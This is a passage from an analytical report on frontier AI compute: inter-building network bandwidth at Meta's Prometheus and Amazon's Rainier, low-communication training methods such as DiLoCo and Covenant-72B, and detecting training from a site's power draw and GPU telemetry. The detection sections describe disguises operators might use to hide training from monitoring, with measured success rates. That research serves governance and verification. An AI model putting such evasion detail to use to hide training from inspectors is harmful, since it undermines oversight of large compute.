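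The spare capacity may also have more ordinary purposes. It lets engineers take some BAG switches out of service without stopping a job, and it simplifies scheduling, as in OpenAI's network. It is also fairly cheap. Giving 240,000 GPUs a ratio of 4.5:1 takes about 107,000 transceivers, which at $1,000 to $10,000 each would come to 0.6% to 6% of the $17.8 billion that Epoch AI estimates the site has cost so far. The ratio is therefore strong evidence that Meta wanted to train across buildings, but only weak evidence of how it meant to divide the model.

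Comparing ratios from different generations of hardware also requires knowing the speeds of the network cards and chips. An H100 typically has a 400-gigabit card, so the Llama 4 network's 2.8:1 ratio left each GPU 143 gigabits per second for traffic to other buildings. The newer GPUs have 800 gigabits, so a 4.5:1 ratio leaves each one 178. Capacity per chip therefore rose by a quarter, although the higher ratio alone could suggest a retreat from training across buildings. Since the newer chips compute about 2.5 times as fast, capacity per unit of computing fell by half.

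### What Meta trained at Prometheus

Lee and colleagues report that Meta used the first phase of Prometheus to train its Muse models, including Muse Wonder, which it released in October 2026. They give separate results for pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL), so both took place on the cluster. OpenAI has said only that it "trained" GPT-5.5 at Abilene, so it is still unclear whether pretraining took place there.

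They do not say how many GPUs the largest job used or how many buildings it spanned, but their reliability figures provide a clue. Pretraining spent more than 85% of its time on useful work, with one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours. On 100,000 GPUs, that would be an interruption every 28 minutes, with about 4 minutes lost to each. Salpekar and colleagues needed up to 10 minutes to restart a whole job of that size, but 3 minutes with their fault-tolerant method, so a 100,000-GPU job is plausible if Meta used something similar. With 10-minute restarts, the job could have had no more than about 42,000 GPUs. Both calculations assume that interruptions caused all the lost time. If they caused only part of it, the job could have been smaller.

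Each of the six buildings running in January 2026 held the equivalent of about 70,000 H100s, or about 30,000 Blackwell GPUs, so a job using 42,000 Blackwells would have needed two buildings. Meta had pretrained Llama 4 across buildings, so it very probably did the same with Muse Wonder, though it has not said so outright.

RL runs did useful work more than 90% of the time. This may be because a rollout machine can fail without stopping the others, or because the RL runs were smaller.

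Lee and colleagues describe the full-scale cluster as a million GPUs "all functioning in lockstep". This is a goal, and probably a loose one. Meta has since improved reliability to one interruption per 54,000 GPU-hours, but a million GPUs would still be interrupted about every three minutes, and a job that took 10 minutes to restart would make no progress. Prometheus will also hold three generations of Nvidia hardware, a mixture that caused trouble for xAI. A few large jobs, each on matching chips, seem more likely than one job across the whole cluster.

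Meta's stated plans have also broadened. In September 2025 Meta wrote that the field was "quickly moving beyond the pre-training era" as RL and inference grew in importance, but in the same post it described new scheduling software for long-distance training. A year later Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*, presented the BAG layer as the way to build clusters from several sites and discussed how large training jobs on it handle failures. They said Meta's latest networks support its Muse assistant as well as its models, so the company does not reserve them for training.

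### Half a million chips in Indiana

Rainier uses Amazon's own Trainium2 chip, which is about two thirds as fast as an H100. Sixteen chips make a server, and four servers make an UltraServer, in which fast links called NeuronLinks let the 64 chips work almost as one. Amazon says a second network, Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), connects UltraServers "inside and across data centers". An UltraServer therefore has roughly the same role as a rack of 72 GPUs at Prometheus, and EFA does the work of both the building fabric and the BAG layer.

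Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) described Project Rainier in December 2024 as a cluster of 400,000 chips for Anthropic. The campus in New Carlisle had seven buildings and nearly 500,000 chips when Amazon opened it in October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Those chips have about as much computing power as 330,000 H100s. Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* gives the full plan as 30 buildings and 2.2 gigawatts.

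Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* (2025) reports that Rainier itself would have more than a million chips by the end of 2025. PPC Land instead reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, would run on more than a million chips by then, a total that could include chips at Amazon's other sites.

Amazon first presented Rainier as a training machine. In July 2025, Data Center Frontier's *Amazon’s Project Rainier Sets New Standard for AI Supercomputing at Scale* (2025) reported Amazon's claim that Rainier would be the world's most powerful computer for training AI. By the time it opened in October, its stated purpose was both training and inference. The change may reflect Anthropic's growth more than any change in the design. Anthropic's annualized revenue was only about $1 billion at the start of 2025, and its need for inference capacity grew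 with its sales.

The site was in use by then. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said in an interview quoted in Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* that Anthropic was running about 500,000 chips in Indiana. Constellation Research reports that Anthropic was using them to train Claude and for other work. Anthropic said Rainier offered more than five times the computing used for its earlier models, according to Digital Watch's *Trainium2 power surges as AWS’s Project Rainier enters service for Anthropic*. If so, those models used at most the equivalent of about 67,000 H100s. But like Guthrie's remark about GPT-5, Anthropic's figure compares capacity, not the size of single jobs.

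None of these statements names a model that Anthropic pretrained at Rainier or gives the split of chips between training and inference, and all of them date from the site's first months. The evidence for 2026 is indirect. In May, Anthropic was so short of chips for its customers that it rented Colossus, so it had a strong reason to serve users from Rainier too. It could also train on Google's TPUs. Chips from different makers are very hard to combine in one synchronous training job, but any of them can serve users. Rainier may therefore have shifted towards inference during 2026, but this is a guess based on Anthropic's circumstances.

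### Do the two networks differ as their purposes would predict?

Meta built Prometheus for its own models, while Amazon built Rainier for a customer that had to serve a fast-growing number of users. If a cluster's purpose determined its design, Rainier should have the lower-bandwidth network.

Rainier and Prometheus have almost the same network bandwidth per chip relative to the computing speed of their chips. An UltraServer at Rainier has 12.8 terabits per second of EFA bandwidth, or 200 gigabits per second for each chip. That is a quarter of what a GPU at Prometheus has, but a Trainium2 also has only about a quarter of the computing speed of a Blackwell GPU. Serving users would not have required this much bandwidth at Rainier, so Amazon evidently took its use for training seriously too.

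The difference, if there is one, would be in the links between buildings, and Amazon's phrase "across data centers" fits almost any capacity. Seven buildings with 500,000 chips in total have about 71,000 each, and the chips in one building could together send 14 petabits per second. With Meta's ratio, each building would need links of about 3.2 petabits per second. Links of 220 terabits per second, a ratio of 65:1, would be enough for the gradients of a 2-trillion-parameter model. Even 1,000:1 would be enough for inference. Knowing which ratio Amazon chose would reveal a great deal about what it expected Anthropic to do there.

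This number matters more at Rainier than at the other sites because each of its buildings holds less computing power, about 48,000 H100 equivalents. A run the size of OpenAI's 75,000-GPU job would need four Rainier buildings. If the links between buildings had low bandwidth, the largest ordinary pretraining job at Rainier would be smaller than one that fits in a single building at Abilene, even though the Rainier campus has more than twice as many chips as that building has H100 equivalents.

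The use of EFA between Rainier's buildings is weak evidence of a plan to train across them. Amazon sells EFA throughout its cloud and would probably have installed it there whatever Anthropic planned. Meta's new layer of switches is better evidence of such a plan, because Meta had to develop it to join its buildings.

The word "ultracluster" is no more informative. *Amazon's Constellation of Compute*, citing The New York Times, describes a plan to join the Indiana buildings with others as far away as Mississippi in one "ultracluster". Amazon uses the term as a product name for large groups of linked servers. A link between those states might carry gradients, or only new model weights and customers' requests.

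## Training that tolerates slow links

Google, Microsoft and Meta built fast links between buildings or sites because ordinary pretraining exchanges a full gradient at every step. Since 2023, researchers have developed methods that exchange results far less often. If these methods work for the largest models, a company could pretrain such a model across several sites over connections that many data centres already have, without special fibre from which observers could infer its plans. The published evidence so far comes from much smaller models.

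### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced at Google DeepMind. Each site holds a full copy of the model, and training proceeds in rounds:

1. All *M* sites start from the same parameters, θ_old.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the data for *H* steps without contacting the others. Inside the site, the chips still exchange gradients at every step.
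3. Each site subtracts its new parameters, θ_m, from the old ones. The difference, called the outer gradient, sums up everything the site changed during the round.
4. The sites average their outer gradients.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, applies the average to the old parameters. Every site starts the next round from the result.

The average in the fourth step is

Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

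The simplest outer optimizer would subtract Δ from θ_old, which just gives the average of the *M* models. This performed poorly in the experiments. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total *v* of past changes, so that directions that recur from round to round gain weight:

*v*_new = μ × *v*_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − η × (Δ + μ × *v*_new)

Here μ, often 0.9, sets how much of the earlier changes carries over, and η, the outer learning rate, sets the size of the update.

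The outer gradient has one number for every parameter, so each exchange is as large as in synchronous training, but exchanges happen far less often. In the earlier example of two sites, a trillion parameters and 5-second steps, each site sends 16 terabits per exchange. Exchanging every 500 steps, or 2,500 seconds, instead of every step cuts each site's average traffic from 3.2 terabits per second to 6.4 gigabits per second.

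The link has to be faster than that average if the chips stop computing during the exchange. To add no more than 5% to the computing time, the data must cross within 125 seconds. This requires 128 gigabits per second, compared with 64 terabits per second for synchronous training.

The original experiment was tiny by current standards. Its main model had 150 million parameters, and eight workers, each with text on different topics, exchanged results every 500 steps. The model started from 24,000 steps of ordinary training and then went through 128 rounds of DiLoCo. It reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for synchronous training that used the same amount of data and time. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.)

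That baseline was somewhat weak because it used batches eight times the normal size. Synchronous training with normal batches and eight times as many steps reached 14.72, though it took eight times as long. The experiment therefore showed that rare exchanges could work, but not that they could do so without making the model worse.

### Smaller bursts and larger models

A link that is busy for two minutes and then idle for 40 is a poor use of money. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes that spread the traffic out and reduced it:

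- The sites exchange a few layers at a time, on a schedule, instead of the whole model at once.
- Each site keeps training while the data travels, and blends the result into its own copy a step or more later. A delay of up to ten steps raised the loss (the model's average prediction error) by less than 0.2%.
- The sites send 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 or 32.

A test of this method used a model with 1 billion parameters, trained in two copies on 250 billion tokens. The loss was 2.45, the same as with synchronous training, but the copies exchanged 11 terabytes of data instead of 4,418. Over a link of 1 gigabit per second, the estimated training time fell from 1,097 hours to 8.75.

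In simulations, a 100-billion-parameter model needed only 1 to 5 gigabits per second of bandwidth to keep its chips busy 95% of the time, no more than a 1-billion-parameter model needed. Larger models take longer to compute each step, which leaves more time to exchange data. But a company that adds chips to keep its steps short would lose this advantage.

Two months later, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how DiLoCo's quality changes with model size. They tuned the settings separately for models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, then used the results to predict good settings for two larger models. Workers exchanged updates every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than with synchronous training.

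| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.18% | +0.18% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | +0.29% | not tested |

The penalty shrinks steadily as models grow, up to 2.4 billion parameters. With four copies, it then rises slightly between 4 and 10 billion. The rise may be noise, but it is a reason not to extend the trend to a trillion parameters with much confidence.

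The comparison also slightly favours DiLoCo. Charles and colleagues found that training a single copy with the outer optimizer also gives a lower loss than ordinary training, by 0.19% at 10 billion parameters. Any company with one large site could do the same. Compared with that single copy, two copies do not raise the loss, and four raise it by about 0.5%. Going from 4 to 10 billion parameters took 6.25 times as much computing and lowered the loss by 6%, so making up half a percent would take roughly 15% more computing.

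### Google's tests in 2026

In both versions of DiLoCo, the sites had to wait for one another at each exchange, so one broken site could delay the rest. A Google team removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Groups of chips called learners each train a copy of the model, and a central program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors, keeps the shared version.

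The team cut the model into 24 fragments. At each step, the syncer collects one fragment from the learners that are ready. It can proceed with only one learner, but waits briefly for others if there is time. It then merges their versions, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data, and sends the result back to the learners, which never stop to wait for it.

The team found that when many copies are merged, the learners' outer gradients largely cancel because they point in nearly unrelated directions. The average of eight outer gradients is only about 1/√8, or 35%, as long as each one. The team therefore averaged the lengths and directions separately and then combined them. With 16 learners, doing this for most of the model raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5.

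The method's main purpose was to survive hardware failures, which matter on a single campus too. If 1.2 million chips each fail once a year, one fails about every 26 seconds. In simulations of such a cluster, training with eight learners spent 88% of the time on useful work, compared with 58% for synchronous training that could drop broken groups of chips and continue, and 27% for synchronous training that could not. A company might therefore adopt the method even if all its chips were in one place.

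The models performed close to those trained synchronously. At 9 billion parameters, the largest size compared, they averaged 68.0 against 67.8 on text and 55.3 against 56.2 on images. After further training, a 5-billion-parameter model from the new method did worse on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) but much better on mathematics (35.4 against 23.8). Such large differences in both directions suggest that the tests are noisy. The team also cites a contrary result by Acker and colleagues, whose variant of DiLoCo did worse than synchronous training from the pretraining stage on.

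*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a test over real distances, in which eight learners in four regions of the United States trained a model with 12 billion parameters. The connections ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centres can provide. The run was about as fast as the same run inside one data centre and more than 20 times as fast as synchronous training over the same connections. The team calls the comparison with synchronous training "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning a large synchronous run would reserve more bandwidth. The comparison with a single data centre is more useful, though it measured only speed.

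The next table applies each method's settings to the trillion-parameter model, with two sites and 5-second steps. The first two rows assume that computing stops during the exchange, which may add 5% to computing time. The other rows assume that traffic is spread evenly and overlaps with computing.

| Method | Steps between full exchanges | Bits per parameter | Average traffic from each site | Link speed needed |
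|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training | 1 | 16 | 3.2 terabits per second | 64 terabits per second |
| DiLoCo, 2023 | 500 | 16 | 6.4 gigabits per second | 128 gigabits per second |
| Streaming DiLoCo, 2025 | 100 | 4 | 8 gigabits per second | 8 gigabits per second |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 24 | 16 | 133 gigabits per second | 133 gigabits per second |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with compression | 24 | 4 | 33 gigabits per second | 33 gigabits per second |

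The newest method sends more data than the older ones because it exchanges more often. Its uncompressed traffic would still fit on one 800-gigabit optical channel, and the link between Microsoft's Fairwater sites may have hundreds of these channels. With eight sites and a ring exchange, each site would send 1.75 times as much data as with two, which would still fit.

The method also makes it easier to combine different chips. The Google team ran learners on two generations of TPU, and the slowest was 18% behind the fastest. When the syncer waited briefly for slower learners, the models were about as good as those from a fully synchronous exchange, and no chips were left idle. xAI's chips in Memphis differed much more, by a factor of about 2.5, but engineers could use more chips in each learner that runs on the slower type. A run of this kind might therefore work despite the mixture of chips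 and the poor link that reportedly stopped xAI from training on three campuses as planned.

Google does not seem to have moved its main models to the method yet. In July 2026, *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) still described it as research into using idle capacity across the company's data centres.

### The largest model trained this way

Companies with huge clusters have published only small tests of training over slow links. The largest known run was by people with few chips and ordinary internet connections. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. They describe it as the largest run of its kind in both model size and computing.

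Anyone could join, and up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each typically with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. A program checked whether each contribution improved the model, and a blockchain system rewarded the useful ones. Participants trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging results, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time.

Sending only the largest changes kept the exchange short. The software divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and picked the 64 largest changes in each. It used 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 bits for its position in the block, which made the data 146 times smaller than at 32 bits per parameter. It added whatever it left out to the next round's changes, so that small but persistent corrections eventually got through.

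The reported connection speeds do not quite fit these settings. Each participant's contribution is about 16 gigabits, so downloading 19 others means receiving about 300 gigabits, which would take ten minutes at the stated limit of 500 megabits per second. Finishing in 70 seconds would require roughly 4 gigabits per second, so the limit may have applied to each GPU, or the unit may have been megabytes. Both speeds are far below that of a dedicated training link.

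The model performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for Llama 2. Meta trained Llama 2 on nearly twice as many tokens, but the newer model had better data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training method.

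Earlier internet runs had more modest results. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, used DiLoCo on up to 14 servers, which spent 18% of their time waiting for exchanges. Psyche Consilience, with 40 billion parameters and a different method, scored 24.2% on MMLU when Lidin and colleagues tested it, about the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions.

Training over slow links is still done at a far smaller scale than frontier training. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI's figures put Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly a thousand times as many. The 75,000-GPU pretraining job that OpenAI and its partners described used almost 500 times as many GPUs as Covenant-72B.

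Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that training runs over the internet are growing about twentyfold a year. At that pace they would need more than two years to reach Grok 4's level, and the frontier will have moved by then. Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but doubts that developers who use this method will gather enough chips this decade. Newer designs make it easier to take part. In *Agora* (2026), each participant holds only some of the model's layers, so none needs enough memory for a full copy, but the layers with the fewest machines limit the speed of the whole run.

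*Distributed and Decentralised Training* distinguishes large cloud companies that train across their own clusters from volunteers who train over the internet. The volunteers have shown that infrequent, heavily compressed exchanges of data can produce a usable 72-billion-parameter model. Google and Meta have enough chips to try the same method with trillions of parameters, but no one has published a comparison with synchronous training at anything near that size.

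### Reinforcement learning across sites

Reinforcement learning (RL) spread over separate sites is much closer to everyday use, because the sites that generate rollouts never exchange gradients. Ruan and colleagues point out that the hard part is sending each new version of the model from one central trainer to many scattered machines.

The start-up Prime Intellect demonstrated the arrangement with *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a model with 32 billion parameters. One group of machines did the training, while others around the world generated rollouts. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights come to 512 gigabits, which take about eight and a half minutes to download over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. The rollout machines would have been idle much of the time if they had waited for every new version, so they kept working with an old one.

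The resulting rollouts are stale, meaning they come from an earlier version of the model than the one the trainer is updating. If they are too old, the trainer corrects behaviour the model no longer shows. This lag doesn't occur when the same chips take turns generating and training. Within one data centre, systems that do both at once usually use rollouts one step old. In INTELLECT-2, the rollouts were two or more steps old, depending on how long the weights took to arrive.

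In the system described in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), the trainer never waits either. It exchanges weights and rollouts with the other machines about every six minutes. Between exchanges, it trains on stored rollouts, favouring newer ones and discarding those that are too old.

The trainer's connection can become the bottleneck when it has to supply many sites. Suppose it can send 10 gigabits per second and has to deliver the 512 gigabits of new weights to 100 sites that can each receive 1 gigabit per second. Sending each site a separate copy would take 85 minutes. *ECHO-2* (2026) describes arranging the machines in chains, where each machine passes the data to the next as it arrives. With ten chains of ten sites, all 100 would have the weights after about nine minutes.

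The staleness of rollouts, counted in training steps, depends on both the speed of the link and the length of a step. With steps of almost four hours, as in Kimi K2's RL run, even the 87.5-minute transfer that Jiang and colleagues measured would make rollouts less than half a step older.

The best commercial example is still Cursor's Composer 2, whose rollouts were spread over two continents. There is no comparable account of pretraining a trillion-parameter model over slow links.

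Spreading the work out is optional, though, and Prime Intellect did not keep doing it. The company trained INTELLECT-3, a 106-billion-parameter model released in November 2025, on a single cluster of 512 H200 GPUs, probably because a company can rent that many in one place. A fast network also removes the problem of stale weights. In *Laminar* (2025), the weights of a 72-billion-parameter model reached 127 other machines in under 1.6 seconds. Distributed RL makes the most sense for a company whose spare chips are already in different places.

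### What a missing link would show

For now, the lack of a fast link between two sites is good evidence against a plan to pretrain one model across them, but the new methods weaken that evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of builders without such a plan have no fast link between their sites, compared with only 5% of builders with a plan. An observer who starts at even odds and finds no fast link should then put the chance of a plan at about 8%. If DiLoCo became common and 40% of builders with a plan had no fast link, the observer should put the chance at 40%.

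The size of a site would also become less informative. Eight sites could share a run of 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, with 12,500 at each site. At 140 kilowatts per rack, each site would draw about 24 megawatts, less than a tenth of one Fairwater building. Because the sites could also use different chips, the total number of chips a company owns would be a better guide to its largest possible run than it is today. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* identifies the spread of training across sites as a problem for regulators, who can easily detect large central clusters.

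Each site still has to train a full copy of the model synchronously, so it needs a fast network between its own chips. The number of sites is also limited, because quality tends to fall as the number of copies grows. The Google team saw slightly worse results with 16 learners than with eight, although it expects larger models and more data to reduce the difference. A company could not spread a frontier run across hundreds of small server rooms without a further advance.

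Builders that still pay for fast links and very large network fabrics may want synchronous pretraining, and the savings can justify the cost. Four sites as expensive as Microsoft's first Wisconsin building would cost $56 billion, or about $2.8 billion for every 90 days if the owner writes them off over five years. If training four copies of the model really takes 15% more computing than synchronous training, each 90-day run would waste about $400 million. Fast links between the sites might cost about as much, but they would serve many runs. With only two sites, there was no such penalty in the tests, so the case for a fast link is much weaker.

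Others may distrust the new methods too much to risk a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars on them, even after seeing DiLoCo match synchronous training at 10 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues offer some reassurance, having found that the best outer learning rate barely changed with model size, so developers could set it using small models. Douillard and colleagues suspect that synchronous training dominates partly because thousands of researchers have spent years tuning it. If so, builders may keep buying fast networks for some time after they stop needing them.

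A third group may not want to commit to one approach. Epoch AI notes that the current trend towards RL and synthetic data favours scattered sites, but that a new advance could reverse that trend. A company with a fast network could also combine the two kinds of method, training synchronously across nearby sites and communicating only rarely with distant ones.

In April 2026, Google published its Decoupled DiLoCo results and announced Virgo, a network fabric for 134,000 chips in one data centre. Google's engineers must have begun designing Virgo well before they had those results, so the announcement is weak evidence of whether they trust the method. A network that Google starts to design now would be better evidence.

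## Telling training from inference once a site is running

A company that pays for a fast network may still use the site mainly for inference, so an observer needs evidence from the running site to tell what the chips are doing. The site's power use is the most promising evidence, because synchronous training causes the power swings that Microsoft tries to smooth at Fairwater.

### Why a synchronous job shows up in the power draw

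*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, uses measurements from a large training job to explain why power draw swings during training. In each step, the chips compute at close to full power and then exchange gradients. While they wait for one another, their draw can fall almost to the idle level. Because all the chips do this at the same moment, the swings add up.

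If 100,000 chips in a synchronous job each draw 300 watts less during the exchange, the site's draw falls by 30 megawatts. If the same chips instead served users from about 1,400 separate racks, each rack's draw might swing by 22 kilowatts, independently of the others. The sum of such swings typically grows only with the square root of their number, so the site's total draw would vary by about 0.8 megawatts.

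In the job that Choukse and colleagues measured, most of the variation in power was between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or from one cycle every five seconds to three a second. They estimate that swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts at the largest scale. Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, reports in *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* that the same pattern appears in the rack, the data centre and the grid connection. Software that exchanges gradients while the chips keep computing makes the dips in power shallower, but most jobs still pause noticeably at the end of each step.

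Long transmission lines and neighbouring generators naturally oscillate at similar frequencies, and regular swings in a site's power draw can amplify these oscillations. The swings also wear out equipment on site. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026), a Bloomberg report based on interviews with more than three dozen power experts, describes failing batteries, generators and cooling systems. One unnamed person told Malik that gas turbines at Colossus had developed cracks and that the site now has batteries to smooth its power draw. This fits xAI's account of training Grok there, though SpaceX did not respond to Malik's questions.

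### How smoothing hides the pattern

Each of the three remedies that Microsoft and its partners developed makes a training site look more like an inference site.

When the chips' activity drops, software can give them filler work, such as unneeded matrix multiplications. Microsoft's version could hold the chips at full power while slowing the real job by less than 5%. Nvidia's GB200 chips can instead enforce a minimum power draw of up to 90% of their rated power. In a simulation based on the measured job, this raised energy use by 10.5%. Batteries or capacitors in the racks waste much less energy, because they charge while the chips exchange data and discharge while the chips compute, but they cost more to install.

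The power floor leaves some of the pattern visible. Chips can briefly exceed their rated power by 10%, so their draw can still vary by 20% of that rating. Choukse and colleagues note that a 100-megawatt job using only a power floor could not meet a utility's 10-megawatt limit on fluctuations. Filler work or a large enough energy store could remove nearly all of the pattern.

A visible swing in power draw is therefore strong evidence of synchronous work, but a steady draw does little to rule it out. The largest jobs strain the grid most, so their operators have the most reason to smooth the draw, even if they have nothing to hide.

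### Daily cycles

Utilities usually check customers' power use against their schedules every 5 to 15 minutes. This is far too infrequent to show individual training steps, but it can show the daily cycle of inference demand, since users send more requests by day than at night.

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) combined power measurements at an American national laboratory with request data from Microsoft's cloud to simulate a year at a small inference site. Demand rose after 9 in the morning, fell after 10 in the evening and was lower at weekends. When the site was busy 40% of the time on average, its peak power draw was about twice its average draw. At 80%, the peak was only 1.2 times the average, because the servers were often full, which flattened the daily cycle. Inference sites might therefore show little daily cycle if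 the company using them is as short of chips as Anthropic was in spring 2026.

A daily cycle in power draw does not prove that a site is running inference either. Vercellino and colleagues also simulated a site running many training and fine-tuning jobs, using job records from a Chinese AI laboratory, and found a daily cycle there too, because researchers submit more jobs during the day. A single pretraining run should instead draw a steady level of power for weeks, with sudden drops when the job fails and restarts.

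Some owners also use their chips for other work when demand for inference is low. According to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek moved chips from inference to research and training at night. Over one day, inference used up to 2,224 GPUs and an average of 1,814, which left an average of about 410 for other jobs. The total power draw could have stayed almost level even though the chips switched tasks every evening.

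### Finding training with a power meter

Several research groups have tried to detect training automatically so that governments could check compliance with limits on training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that uses a power meter at the site's grid connection. The operator has to let inspectors install the meter, but the inspectors do not have to trust the operator's statements or equipment.

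The software looks for the regular rhythm of training steps. This is harder than it sounds, because the length of a step drifts as chips heat up or slow down. The method, which comes from sonar and gravitational-wave research, cuts a five-minute recording into *N* overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and gives the recording a score:

*V* = (1/*N*) × max [ Σ *L*(*k*_j, *j*) − Σ |*k*_j − *k*_(j−1)| ]

Here *k*_j is the frequency band that a possible path occupies in piece *j*, and *L* measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far that band stands out from the others. The second sum penalises jumps between bands. A training rhythm that drifts slowly therefore scores higher than random variation.

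In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs while wrongly flagging 1% of recordings from sites doing inference. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A 1% false alarm rate would still mean about three false alarms a day at a site doing only inference, so Kimpson and colleagues also developed a test that combines many recordings.

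An operator could try to disguise the rhythm by adding pauses or varying the work in each step. Of eight kinds of disguise, only extreme variation of the work was very effective. Its strongest form hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings, but a day of recordings still exposed 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. In a test with a tiny model of 30 million parameters, training with this disguise took 93% more computing to reach the same result.

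These results come from a simulation of a data centre, and its inference part has not been checked against real measurements. The simulated training steps are also short. The method searches for cycles between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, but a five-second step repeats at 0.2 hertz and Meta's 20-second steps repeat at 0.05 hertz. A five-second cycle would still leave weaker traces within the search range, and inspectors could search lower frequencies by analysing longer stretches of data. Even so, the 96% figure may not hold for the largest pretraining runs.

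The simulations also leave out energy storage large enough to flatten the site's power draw. Inspectors could place a meter between the storage and the chips. DiLoCo and similar methods would not by themselves hide training from the meter, because the chips within each site still exchange gradients at every step. Inference can be mistaken for training if it follows a regular schedule, as when a site processes large batches of prompts.

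### Measurements closer to the chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 GPU and recorded the current ten million times a second. From five seconds of data, their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not encountered. The parameter update at the end of a training step was especially easy to recognise because it draws less power than the rest of the step.

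The most effective of the study's four disguises was mixing small training updates with a lot of inference. Software that had not been prepared for this disguise detected between 48% and 88% of cases, and adding a rule aimed at the parameter update raised this to at least 98%. The four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. The probe needs physical access to the chips and probably continuous supervision, which would be a great burden at a site with 100,000 chips.

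A cloud provider may be able to detect training without probes. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic within the server. The method takes each reading once per second and never examines the customer's model or data. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, it identified training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work.

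The software's accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when an opponent who had studied how it worked disguised jobs in new ways. Disguised jobs that ran on several GPUs were easier to catch, with accuracy of at least 99.6%, but the largest of these used only eight GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari say training is hard to hide for a physical reason, which is that it needs roughly three times as much energy per token as inference. Training also works backward through the model, and this takes about twice as much computing as running it forward.

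This method suits a provider that wants to check its tenants. But most cloud customers control their GPUs directly, according to Choukse and colleagues, so the provider may need the customer's help to collect the readings. If the chips' owner is hiding the training, it can forge the readings, so inspectors would need chips with tamper-resistant reporting.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to identify

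None of these three studies tests whether its method can distinguish pretraining from reinforcement learning (RL). The methods would probably classify most of an RL run as inference, because generating rollouts is inference.

Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models. During reinforcement learning, the GPUs that generated rollouts drew about 600 watts each, doing work the paper calls "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment". The GPUs that trained the model drew only 130 to 220 watts, because they spent about 75% of the time waiting for rollouts. The paper's totals imply about 650 watts per GPU for pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model, so average power hardly distinguishes pretraining from rollout generation.

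A classifier that examined every chip at an RL site would probably label the rollout machines as inference and the trainer as training, the same labels it would give at a site running a pretraining job beside a chatbot service. How chip use varies over time may help tell the two sites apart. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), where an AI agent ran various jobs on a few GPUs, pretraining kept them steadily busy and RL used them in short bursts. The test was very small, though, and large RL systems that generate and train at the same time are designed to avoid idle gaps between bursts.

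Network traffic should separate the two better. In the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model, the gradient exchange in pretraining averaged 240 times the data rate of the weight updates in RL. An operator who could see tens of thousands of chips exchanging gradients every few seconds would also know roughly how large the job was, which labels for individual chips don't show. A large synchronous exchange would rule out a site that was only generating rollouts, but it would not prove pretraining, because a big RL trainer makes the same kind of exchange. None of the three classifiers uses traffic between servers, and outsiders would have to rely on the operator or install their own equipment to see it.

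### Proposals for checking limits on large runs

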